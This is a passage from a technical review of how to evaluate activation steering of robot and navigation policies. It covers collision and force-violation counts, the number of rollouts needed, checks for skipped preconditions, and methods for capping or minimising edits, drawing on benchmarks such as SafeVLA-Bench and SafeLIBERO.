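Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured both kinds of mismatch in policies without steering. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, and checked each rollout for violations as well as success. A violation is, for example, a contact force above 200 newtons or a push that moves an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres. Their published rates give four possible outcomes:

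| Policy and benchmark | Success, no violation | Success with a violation | Failure, no violation | Failure with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 75.2% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa-365 | 20.9% | 26.3% | 19.8% | 33.0% |

The first column of figures shows the safe success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the goal without a collision or another listed violation. π0.5 reaches the goal far more often than OpenVLA, though about 22% of each policy's rollouts include a violation. GR00T N1.5 reaches the goal in 47% of rollouts, but in only 21% without a violation.

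Evaluators should count a steered robot's violations over all rollouts, not just successful ones. When Tcheng and Zhu clamped "up" neurons at 20, at most 2% of rollouts succeeded, so unsafe successes couldn't exceed 2% whatever the arm hit. But a stalled arm also looks safe when all rollouts are counted, because it touches nothing. Fan and colleagues checked for this by counting the violation-free failures in which the robot never touched anything. These were at most 7% of rollouts for any policy and usually zero, but a strong edit could raise that share considerably.

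### Collisions on the way to a navigation goal

The most detailed collision counts come from robots that drive. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published navigation agents on 1,839 simulated indoor routes, again without steering. An agent follows a written instruction and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. The simulator registers a collision whenever it has to cut a forward step short because the step would leave the free floor.

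Each agent ran every route twice. One run used the setting most researchers use, which lets an agent slide along a wall when it hits one, and the other used a setting in which the wall blocks the step.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Successes with a collision, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with a collision, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 31.4% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 42.3% |
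| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 10.4% | 20.9% |

With sliding, OmniNav succeeded most often and also had the largest share of successes with a collision. The median first contact came between 32 and 46% of the way through the episode, so the collisions weren't limited to bumps at the destination.

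With blocking, the share of moves that ended in a collision rose from 4–8% to 14–62%. The share of successes with a collision still fell for five of the six agents, because many agents got stuck against an obstacle and failed, and this measure leaves out failures. A strong edit would distort the measure in the same way.

How an evaluator detects contact matters even more than the simulator setting. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot tries to move but stays in place. With sliding enabled, this test missed 78 to 88% of the episodes in which the simulator had registered contact. For ETP-R1, it would have found collisions in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%. A similar test would probably miss an arm that grazes a shelf but still reaches its commanded positions.

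Pham and colleagues recorded no force, speed or damage, so brushing a door frame counts the same as driving into a vase. Readers therefore can't tell from their contact rates how often contact would do harm. When Makowski and colleagues steered navigation robots in the real world, they counted a trial as a failure if the robot committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop, but not for contact alone.

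### What to record

Fan and colleagues list ways to obtain force, contact and grasp signals on a real robot and in MuJoCo, the physics engine that both of their benchmarks use. The table draws on that list and adds clearance and speed near people, which they don't score.

| Measure | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with anything but the target | The engine's list of touching pairs, minus those the task requires | Joint-torque sensing and a model of the scene; cameras to see which objects moved |
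| Peak force | The largest contact force at any step | A force sensor at the wrist for the gripper and its load; joint torques for the rest of the arm |
| Smallest clearance | The shortest distance from the robot or its load to any other object | Depth cameras combined with the robot's joint angles |
| Speed near people | The speed of the robot part nearest to a simulated person | Joint encoders and a tracked dummy |
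| Drops | The object leaves the gripper and falls before the intended release | Video, or the gripper's own signal that it is holding something |
| Safe success | The goal check combined with limits on the other measures | The same |

The tester has to decide in advance which contacts and movements the task requires. Opening a drawer requires touching it, and putting a wine bottle in a rack requires tilting it by about 60°. Fan and colleagues switch off the rules that conflict with each task, but some conflicts may remain. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule, so an evaluator who saw only the steered rollouts would wrongly attribute the violations to steering.

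Force limits need the same care because the choice of limit greatly changes the results. Averaged over the RoboCasa-365 policies, 71% of successes are unsafe with a limit of 100 newtons, 46% with 200 and 26% with 500. The 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and is only a stand-in for a safety limit in the simulator. The mug in the earlier example, which presses against the top of the microwave with 60 newtons, would pass this limit but fail the benchmark's stricter 50-newton limit for fragile objects.

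It is therefore better to store the raw measurements and apply limits afterwards. In the benchmark, rescoring 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. Measurements have to be frequent, because the typical force violation in LIBERO lasted a single control step, or 50 milliseconds. Even then, simulated peak forces are approximate, because MuJoCo smooths out very brief impacts.

The benchmark has a rule for drops, but no LIBERO rollout ever broke it, probably because of how it is defined. The rule applies only while the gripper is touching an object, and it checks whether the target has sunk more than 2 centimetres below its baseline height. A mug that falls from 20 centimetres has already left the gripper, so the rule misses it. A more useful rule would record a drop whenever the object leaves the gripper and falls more than a few centimetres outside the goal area.

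Drops did occur on hardware, where the team judged them from video. They ran SmolVLA 40 times on an SO-101, a low-cost arm that had to put groceries in a box. The arm lifted the object in 28 rollouts, and in 6 of those the object slipped or fell too early. In four of those six it landed in the box anyway, so 4 of the 26 successes were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34%).

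The benchmark's largest remaining gap is that it doesn't measure speed near people. Its scenes contain no people, so it reports gripper speed but doesn't count it as a violation. An evaluator has to add a simulated person, or at least mark the zone where one would stand, and record the speed of whichever part of the robot is closest, because the elbow may be swinging towards someone's head while the gripper moves slowly.

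### Scenes with something to hit

A collision count also depends on what the robot can collide with. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the arm rarely hits objects in the original LIBERO scenes. They built SafeLIBERO by adding household objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each, for a total of 1,600, and an episode doesn't end when a collision occurs.

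Without any safety layer, π0.5 reached the goal in 57.8% of these episodes but avoided every collision in only 17.1%. Even if all the collision-free episodes were successes, the robot both collided and reached the goal in at least 40.7% of episodes, or about 70% of its successes. Some collisions also caused failures, for example when the arm knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same benchmark and directly reports the safe success rate and the average number of simulation steps in contact. The step count helps distinguish a brief touch from a long scrape, but it is a poor measure of force. OopsieVerse, another 2026 benchmark, comes closer to measuring harm. According to Fan and colleagues, it converts contact forces, heat and liquid into damage on a scale from 0 to 100, and a safe completion requires every object to stay above 95.

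There are no published results for a steered arm on any of these benchmarks. SafeLIBERO is probably the best one to start with for testing an edit towards "high" or "fast", because it has obstacles that an overshooting arm could hit. Some obstacles would have to be above the arm's usual path. Otherwise, an edit that raises the arm would look safer just because the arm clears low obstacles such as a milk carton.

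### An edit that reduced collisions

*Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the only detailed collision counts for an activation edit, and that edit was designed to prevent collisions. The paper applies it to quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, which all run the same small policy. The policy receives the drone's own state, the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and the distances to nearby obstacles. The edited layer represents these inputs as an activation of only 30 numbers.

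The method makes the policy behave as if a crash were closer than it is. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier reads the activation and flags it as unsafe if it resembles those from the 250 steps before a collision.
2. If the activation is safe, the policy continues unchanged.
3. After three flagged steps in a row, a small recurrent network predicts what the activation would be ten steps later on a path that ends in a collision.
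4. The prediction replaces the part of the current activation that represents neighbours and obstacles. The part that represents the drone's own motion stays as it is.

The policy has learned to avoid collisions, so it responds to this exaggerated danger by turning away earlier.

The tests used eight drones in a simulated room 10 metres on each side. Das and colleagues selected 2,600 starting configurations in which the drones collided at least once under the unedited policy, and replayed each with several different edits.

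| Edit | Total collisions | Flights without a collision | Drones that arrived without colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Predicted activation, neighbours and obstacles only | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |
| Predicted activation, all 30 numbers | 67,951 | 128 | Not given |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
| Reconstruction by an ordinary autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 | 59% |

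The best edit removed 90% of the collisions, which shows that activation edits can make a robot safer. But applying the same prediction to the whole activation produced twelve times as many collisions as no edit. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 produced almost as many, 60,547. Edits meant to make a robot safer therefore need the same collision test as any other edit.

Success can't replace that test, as the last row shows. With the ordinary autoencoder, collisions rose almost sevenfold, yet the share of drones that arrived without colliding also rose by one percentage point. Perhaps a minority of drones collided repeatedly. Evaluators should report both the total number of collisions and the number of rollouts with at least one.

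The 90% figure is hard to apply elsewhere because the test left out every flight in which the unedited policy was safe, so it couldn't detect collisions that the edit caused in such flights. Suppose the policy collides in 500 of 10,000 ordinary flights, and the edit leaves 16% of those, or about 80, with a collision, as it did in the test. If the edit also caused a collision in 1% of the 9,500 safe flights, that would add 95, for a total of about 175 instead of 80. Das and colleagues argue that the edit rarely activates on safe flights, because the classifier is 99.3% accurate on them and the edit needs three flags in a row. That is plausible, but collision counts from unselected flights would show whether it is true. They also tuned the method on the same 2,600 configurations, though tuning alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

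The edit's effect on task completion is unclear too. The 2,175 flights without a collision contained 17,400 drones, but only about 13,300 of all 20,800 drones (64%) arrived without colliding. So at least 4,000 drones, about one in five of the total, avoided every collision but never reached their goal. Some might also have failed without the edit. The paper combines arrival and safety in one figure, so it can't show whether the edit made drones more likely to hover or wander. It gives no flight times. The only added time it reports is for computation, at less than a millisecond per step.

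On hardware, the team flew four Crazyflies, miniature research quadrotors, among cylindrical obstacles in two crossing patterns. In the flights they show without the edit, one drone hit an obstacle in the first pattern and three did in the second. With the edit, all four reached their goals in both patterns. The classifier and predictor together have fewer than 10,000 parameters and ran on the drones' own microcontrollers. The team does not report the number of flights, so these results show that the edit can work on real drones but do not provide a collision rate.

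The same result is less likely for an arm with a VLA. The drone policy keeps its own motion and its surroundings in separate parts of a 30-number activation, and the edit worked only when it kept those parts separate. The residual stream of a VLA has no such obvious division. In a follow-up, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) steer the speed and formation of drones with a small network that learns its edits by trial and error. They subtract a penalty for crashes and contact from the network's reward. Researchers could train an edit towards "fast" for an arm in the same way, but they would then need to evaluate it with test scenes and contact measures that the training didn't use.

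### How many rollouts a collision rate needs

Serious collisions are often rare, so a short test may contain none. If the true collision rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rollouts, all without a collision | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 299 |
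|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the collision rate | 25.9% | 13.9% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Fifty clean rollouts are thus compatible with a collision rate of one in 18. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean rollouts, or about five hours at a minute each. If one collision occurs, the evaluator needs 473 rollouts in total, and has to plan for that possibility before starting.

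A report of "no collisions" is therefore nearly useless without the number of rollouts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends always stating the number of trials alongside a percentage, but many papers don't. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands gave the number behind a reported rate.

To find out whether steering makes collisions more common, the evaluator has to compare two rates. Suppose the robot collides in 2% of unsteered rollouts and 5% of steered ones. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five, the number of rollouts for each condition is roughly

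n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, this is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 rollouts per condition. A slightly more exact formula gives 590. With only 50 rollouts per condition, the expected counts are one collision without steering and two or three with it, a difference too small to show whether steering affects the collision rate.

Counting minor contacts as well may not make the comparison easier. π0.5 already commits a violation in about 22% of LIBERO rollouts. Detecting a rise to 27% would take about 1,160 rollouts per condition, because frequent harmless contacts add noise. Hard impacts and light touches should be counted separately.

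As with task success, matched starting states can reduce the number considerably. McNemar's test, which Pham and colleagues used for their two simulator settings, asks whether the pairs with different results lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The saving depends on how often the same starting states cause a collision in both conditions:

| Unsteered collisions that also occur with steering | Pairs needed to tell 2% from 5% |
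|---|---|
| All | About 260 |
| Half | About 430 |
| No more than chance | About 590 |

In the best case, 260 pairs contain about eight in which only the steered robot collides and none in which only the unsteered one does. Six such pairs would be enough for statistical significance, since the chance of all six going the same way would be 3% if steering had no effect on collisions. If the policy or the simulator is so noisy that the starting state barely predicts the outcome, matching does not reduce the number of trials needed. Using the same random noise in both conditions helps keep the pairs matched.

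All these numbers hold only if the rollouts, or the pairs, are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, lets a robot work through many jobs without resetting the scene, so a box that falls over in the second job may be in the way in the fifth. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or at least allowing for the dependence. If 300 clean rollouts consist of 30 runs of ten jobs, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107 independent rollouts. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 2.8%. Running ten rollouts from each of 30 starting states causes the same problem.

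Clearance can reveal a problem long before there are enough collisions to count. If the smallest clearance in each rollout has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, about 63 rollouts per condition are enough to detect a 1-centimetre drop in the average after an edit. The average can also stay the same while a few rollouts come much closer to the shelf, so the evaluator should look at the smallest values as well. A drop in clearance is a good early reason to reject an edit, but a good average can't replace the 299 clean rollouts.

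Few laboratories will run hundreds of rollouts on a real arm for every edit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to get a valid confidence interval by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. For collisions, the benefit of adding simulated trials depends on whether the simulated and real arms tend to collide in the same situations. The evaluator has to check this for the steered policy as well as the original.

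## Testing for skipped steps and unsafe shortcuts

A robot can finish a rollout without hitting anything and still leave out a step that keeps the task safe. For example, it might let go of a mug before the mug is resting on anything. A robot skips a precondition when it starts a step before that step's required conditions are met. If it still reaches the goal, it has taken an unsafe shortcut, and a check of the final state will count the rollout as a success.

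Unsteered policies also skip steps. *VREgo* (2026) trained robot policies on first-person recordings of people handling blocks. In one task, a rollout could succeed whether or not the gripper opened at the end. One policy opened it in only 9 of the 67 episodes in which it set the cube down, and another in 24 of 73. In one episode the team examined closely, nearly every predicted chunk of 50 actions included the release, but always as the 48th action. The robot switched to a new chunk before reaching that action, so the gripper never opened.

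### How steering could cause a skipped step

No known study has measured whether an edit towards "fast" or "finish" makes a robot start its next step too early. This could happen, for example, when a policy predicts actions in chunks. Suppose the robot carries out the first 16 actions of each chunk before the policy receives a new image, and releasing a mug is the 20th action. If an edit shortens the motion by a quarter, the release becomes the 15th action, and the gripper opens before a new image can show whether the mug has touched down. An edit towards "slow" might instead postpone the release indefinitely.

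The closest direct evidence comes from Swann and colleagues, who strengthened a "carrying" feature in π0.5 and found that the arm went to the destination without grasping anything. Their edit strengthened the internal signal for a later step, and an edit towards "fast" may not affect that signal at all.

A second hypothesis is that an edit damages the policy's internal signal that the hand is holding something, so the arm sets off with an empty hand. The camera image may not correct the mistake. *VREgo* flipped the input that indicates whether the hand is closed, and the predicted grasp flipped in 146 of 155 predictions, while blanking the image changed nothing. The test covered only one episode and changed an input rather than an activation, so it shows how heavily a policy can rely on one signal, but not that steering would damage that signal.

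The effect of an edit probably depends on where in the model it is made. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the gripper's opening was still easy to read from the late layers of a VLA's vision-language part, but edits there no longer changed the gripper command more than control edits did. In the action expert, the edits that flipped the command lay mostly along a single direction at every layer tested. A mistimed grasp is therefore more likely to come from an action-expert edit that happens to overlap with this direction than from an edit to the late vision-language layers.

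A strong edit could also make the robot skip all the other steps in a task. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, an edit to an action expert raised the share of timesteps in which the arm moved in the intended direction from 36% to 100%, but task success fell from 100% to zero. Clamping the feature whose label matched that direction lowered the share to 6%, so a feature labelled "finish" would also need a test of whether clamping it has the effect its label suggests.

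### Suppressing features tied to grasps and releases

Jin and colleagues come closest to testing which internal features a robot needs at particular steps. They reduce each rollout to keyframes, the fewest points that reproduce the gripper's path within a set tolerance when joined by straight lines. LIBERO rollouts have four to seven keyframes on average. They then group keyframes from the same task by camera images, gripper position and command, and how far the rollout has progressed. Groups that appear in at least half of the task's rollouts count as events, such as a grasp or a release.

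To find features tied to an event, they compare each feature's activation z around the keyframe at time t with a template q:

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ)), summed over δ from −5 to 5

The template is either a brief pulse, a step up, or a step down, and its values sum to zero, so a feature that stays at 10 throughout scores zero. A feature that jumps from 0 to 2 as the gripper closes scores 3.3 on the step-up template, as does a feature that jumps from 10 to 12. For comparison, the team also ranked features by their average activation near events and over the whole task, and picked some at random.

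They then set one feature at a time to zero for the whole rollout. The table gives the average task success on LIBERO, with ranges across four layers for π0.5.

| Edited part | No edit | Features that change at events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 95–97% | 94–97% | 96% |
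| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0% | 0% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events matter more than those that are only active. π0.5's action expert collapses under all three rankings, so its results provide little evidence about events. Even in OpenVLA, the features don't seem to be specific to one step of one task. Suppressing them lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the task that had supplied the event and by 17.3 points on a different task.

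Much of the damage in the action expert also comes from the size of the edit. Partially suppressing the top feature lowered success from 99% to 77%, and edits of the same size along directions found without an autoencoder lowered it to 80–91%.

The published examples of failure look like missed or badly timed steps. With one feature suppressed, OpenVLA failed to locate cream cheese, grasp it or put it in a basket. In other OpenVLA rollouts, the gripper moved at the wrong time, or the arm swung much more widely than usual during a task to turn on a stove. With π0.5, the arm became unstable while fetching a bowl and ran out of time after 220 timesteps, while the unedited policy finished the same task in 97. Jin and colleagues show these failures in pictures but don't count how often each kind occurred.

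One of their results does look like a skipped step. When they set one feature in the action expert to zero, the maximum height the robot lifted a bowl to fell by 14 centimetres, and none of 30 rollouts succeeded. The arm had probably stopped picking up the bowl. At half the normal strength, the bowl rose almost as high as before and 29 of 30 rollouts succeeded, so the robot seems to stop lifting the bowl somewhere between half strength and zero.

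Strengthening the same feature didn't cause the lift when the instruction asked for something else. Even without the edit, the policy put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 such rollouts, and the edit lowered the average lift. This is some evidence against the idea that strengthening a feature simply triggers its step, though it comes from only one feature in one task.

The timing of the suppression also matters. The team chose 12 tasks and, for each task, 15 starting states from which the unedited π0.5 succeeded. They then suppressed one feature for part of the rollout.

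| Suppressed period | Task success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the usual finish | 84% |
| Last 30 steps | 71% |
| 30 earlier steps in which the feature was most active | 58% |
| Whole rollout | 17% |
| Last 30 steps, random feature | 92% |

A disturbance lasting thirty steps, or a second and a half, can be enough to ruin a task. An evaluator who turns on an edit for only one phase still has to check the steps that follow.

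Suppressing an event feature in OpenVLA also changed successful rollouts, moving the gripper's path by an average of 4.5 centimetres, compared with 1.8 for a random feature. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that keyframes, which depend only on the gripper's path, miss a slipping object or a switch to another object. An arm carrying nothing may follow much the same path as one carrying a mug, so a test for skipped steps also needs to track the state of the objects.

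A test also needs to record which step went wrong. *VG-Steer* (2026), which guides a robot towards the right object, labels each real-robot rollout with the first event that ended it. With guidance, missed grasps fell from 31 to 13 in one experiment, and grasps of the wrong object fell from 11 to 1 in another. A larger share of the remaining failures were drops during transport.

### Steering a planner

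In some robots, a language or vision-language model chooses the next step by name and a separate controller carries it out. Steering that model could change the order of the steps directly.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, steered a Llama 2 agent that does science tasks in a text-only simulated world. They estimated how likely each step was to lead to success by sampling possible continuations, and built a vector from the difference between activations at successful and failing steps. They added the vector once, at the third step. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that require more resources.

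In one example, the agent had to pick out a thermometer, then a substance, and then sort the substance by its temperature. The unsteered agent followed the wrong order and got stuck in a loop, acting as if it had a thermometer when it didn't. The steered agent followed the right order. This is a text version of the empty-hand problem, but here steering fixed it. Kaur and colleagues don't report how often steering corrected a wrong order or disrupted a right one.

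Editing a navigation model could make it skip a step in its instructions, such as a left turn at the kitchen. When Makowski and colleagues clamped neurons in the navigation model DualVLN to favour "forward" over "turn", left turns fell by 19.3% and right turns by 0.8%. The test covered five episodes, and the team didn't check the routes for skipped steps.

### Benchmarks that check the order of steps

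*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why checking the final state isn't enough. A robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate ends with a clean plate, but the apple has already touched the dirt. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. About a quarter of the safety conditions must hold before a risky action, and the rest require an action afterwards, such as turning off the stove. *EMBGuard* (2026) takes a case from *IS-Bench* in which the robot has to move a blender out of the sink before wiping the sink.

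Planners have much more trouble with the conditions that come first. GPT-4o reached the goal in 81.3% of tasks but did so safely in only 33.8%. It met 81.5% of the "after" conditions that applied and 16.7% of the "before" conditions. When the prompt listed the conditions, GPT-4o met 94% of the "before" ones, so it could follow them but rarely recognised them unaided.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, state the rule for a "before" condition formally. If g is the condition and R(g) is the risky action it guards, then for every step k:

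if aₖ = R(g), then g must hold in sₖ₋₁

Here aₖ is the action at step k and sₖ₋₁ is the state just before it. The benchmark has 248 tasks in which the risk comes from how objects are arranged, such as a book resting on a box that the robot has to move. Another 259 control tasks have no such arrangements. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 73% of the first group and did so safely in 40%. For the control tasks, the figures were 93% and 65%. There is still a gap between the two control figures because those tasks contain other hazards.

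Newer models have replaced all of these planners, so the percentages are dated. The designs are more useful to an evaluator, and they differ in what they accept as safe:

- *SafetyALFRED* (2026) defines six hazards, and the planner must choose the corrective action until the hazard is gone.
- *EmbodiSafety* (2026) has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences. A decision passes only if the model identifies the risk, picks the right kind of response and proposes a workable action.
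- *SafeMind* (2025) asks a language model to judge whether a list of actions is safe.

A program that checks rules against measured states can detect that a gripper opened a third of a second too early, which a language model reading a list of actions can't. But these benchmarks score named actions such as "open" and "place inside", and a VLA produces only motion, so the evaluator has to work out from the log when each step began and ended.

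### Checking a log against ordered conditions

Take the instruction "put the mug in the microwave and close it", and suppose that the door is shut at the start. The robot has to open the door, grip the mug, carry it over, put it inside, let go and close the door. Four rules cover the order:

| Rule | When this step starts | This must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The closed gripper rises from the mug's place | The mug is in the gripper |
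| 2 | The mug comes within 5 cm of the microwave's front | The door is open by at least 80° |
| 3 | The fingers open while holding the mug | The mug rests on a surface |
| 4 | The door starts to swing shut | The mug is inside and the gripper is outside |

Each condition needs a measurable test. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), which trains flying robots to move objects, has a usable test for "in the gripper". Both fingers must press on the object with more than 0.1 newtons, and the gripper must stay within 6 centimetres of the planned grasp point. Four failed readings in a row end the transport. At 20 readings a second, this rule ignores lapses shorter than 0.2 seconds, so brief sensor noise doesn't count as a violation.

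Suppose a step runs from time s to time e. If its precondition holds at s, the robot passes. If the precondition first holds later but before e, the robot made a premature start. If it holds only after e, the order was wrong, and if it never holds, the robot omitted it. Here are four invented rollouts, with times in seconds:

| Rollout | Step | Precondition | Score | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
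| Unsteered | Gripper rises and carries, 6.9–9.3 | Mug held from 6.6 | Pass | Yes |
| Steered | Gripper rises and carries, 6.1–8.4 | Mug held from 6.4 | Premature start | Yes |
| Steered | Gripper rises and carries, 6.0–8.2 | Mug never held | Omission | No |
| Steered | Mug pushed against the door, 5.0–5.8 | Door open from 12.0 | Wrong order | Yes |

The second and fourth rollouts are unsafe shortcuts. In the fourth, the robot reaches a perfect final state, but only after pushing the mug against the closed door, putting it down, opening the door and starting again.

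One rule can detect some failures that another misses. An arm that never goes near the mug doesn't trigger rule 1, but it breaks rule 4 if it then closes the door on an empty microwave. The rules don't detect every failure, so the contact measures are needed for cases such as a mug hitting the top of the microwave, as in the example from Babu and colleagues.

Before trusting the rules, the evaluator should test them on logs that contain known violations, because unsteered successes can only show whether a rule is too strict. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi et al., 2026) fitted safety limits for mobile robots to recorded drives. Limits fitted only to good drives caught none of the hardest kind of violation, but adding deliberately altered drives to the data allowed the limits to catch 46%. For the microwave, the evaluator can change the times in a few good logs, for example so that the door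 opens after the mug arrives, and check that the program names the right rule. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also recommends publishing the conditions with their triggers and including scenes without the hazard. Here, that could be a scene in which the door is already open.

As with the other hazards, steered and unsteered rollouts need separate scores. Rule 1 might give these invented results over 100 matched starting states:

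| Result for rule 1 | Unsteered | Steered towards "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Step never started | 2 | 20 |
| Pass | 92 | 56 |
| Premature start | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong order | 1 | 2 |
| Omission | 3 | 6 |

The edit mainly causes the arm here to lift before the fingers have a firm hold. The extra skipped steps could be due to chance, and only more rollouts would tell. Violations rise from 6 to 24 per 100 rollouts, or from 6% to 30% of the rollouts in which the arm began to lift. The second comparison is fairer because the steered arm never began lifting in 20 rollouts and so could not break the rule in them. Reports should therefore give the number of rollouts that reached each step alongside every violation rate.

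## Limiting the edit inside the model

An edit that makes the arm lift too early or hit a shelf may still be usable if it is smaller or acts for less of the task. The evaluator can cap the edit's size, compute the smallest edit that reaches a target, apply it only during certain phases of the task, or adjust it using feedback. These limits act on the activations rather than the arm, so the evaluator has to repeat the earlier tests with the limit in place.

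### Capping the size

A cap leaves small edits alone and shrinks larger ones to a maximum length L:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, L / ‖Δ‖)

Here Δ is the change to the residual stream, and L is the maximum length allowed. With L = 5, a change of length 20 shrinks to length 5 and keeps its direction, while a change of length 3 stays the same. A fixed vector added at a fixed strength always has the same length, so a cap is mainly useful when the size of the change depends on the input, as with a clamp or a controller.

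The gate in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* multiplies each of its main directions by a number between 1 − β and 1, so the change can't exceed β‖h‖, which is 10% of the stream's length at β = 0.1. Even edits of about this size greatly raised task success, so L has to be set using rollouts.

A safe cap on edit strength may also leave little margin. When Jin and colleagues weakened single features in π0.5's action expert by varying amounts, task success went from collapse to normal within a narrow band of strengths.

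Strengthening features was less disruptive. Raising one feature to 1.5 times its normal activity increased the maximum height of a bowl by 6.1 centimetres, and doing the same to another feature increased it by 7.2 centimetres in a different task. The robot completed all 30 rollouts of the first task and all 20 of the second. These are among the best published examples of a limited edit that produces more height without reducing task success. But the team found the two features by trying six on each task, and one of the two came from a random sample. In a follow-up, strengthening a third feature raised the bowl by only 0.9 centimetres, and strengthening a fourth raised a milk carton no higher than strengthening a randomly chosen feature did. Jin and colleagues call the choice of feature and strength an open problem.

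### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Buurmeijer and colleagues replace the fixed strength with a target range, such as a lift of at least 20 centimetres. Let x be the average of the residual stream over all token positions at one layer. The observer's estimate is

ξ̂ = W · x + b

where W is a list of weights and b is a constant, both fitted to recorded rollouts. The controller looks for the shortest vector u that puts the new estimate in the range:

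ξ_min ≤ W · (x + u) + b ≤ ξ_max

If the estimate is already in the range, u = 0. If it is too low, it has to rise by ξ_min − ξ̂, which means that W · u must equal this gap. Any part of u at right angles to W would make u longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest u has the form cW. Then c‖W‖² = ξ_min − ξ̂, and

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

If the estimate is too high, ξ_max takes the place of ξ_min.

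If W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), with the lift in centimetres, the estimate is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is 10 below a minimum of 20. Since ‖W‖² = 25, the edit is u = (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The new average is (3.2, 2.6), which gives an estimate of exactly 20. Changing only the first number would also reach 20, but would require an edit of length about 3.3.

To shift the average by u, the controller adds u at every token position. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this edit has the smallest sum of squared changes of any that produces the shift. With two positions, for example, moving both by 1 gives a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, while moving only one of them by 2 gives 2² = 4.

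A fixed vector can't adapt in this way. If three situations give estimates of 5, 10 and 23 centimetres, a fixed edit that adds 10 centimetres raises them to 15, 20 and 33. The first is still too low, and the third didn't need to be raised. The controller produces 20, 20 and 23, leaving the third unedited.

The smallest edit can still be large, because its length grows with the gap. If an unfamiliar image made the observer in the example output −50, the edit's length would be 14 instead of 2. A cap on the length is sensible, although the edit would then sometimes fall short of its target.

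### Grasps, objects and lifts

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on π0.5. The table shows how often the robot did what they preferred. "Value vectors" refers to the neuron clamp that Häon and colleagues introduced.

| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a coffee mug by the handle (real arm) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
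| Grip a wine bottle at the base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 50 rollouts on the real arm or 100 in simulation. The gains for the mug and the bottle are far too large to be due to chance. The team fitted the observers on the 50 unedited rollouts, so the mug observer probably learned from only seven handle grasps.

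For the bottle, a value-vector edit meant to encourage the stable grasp at the base made that grasp much rarer, and the robot gripped the top in 97% of rollouts. An operator who relied on the edit's name would have made the robot's grip less stable.

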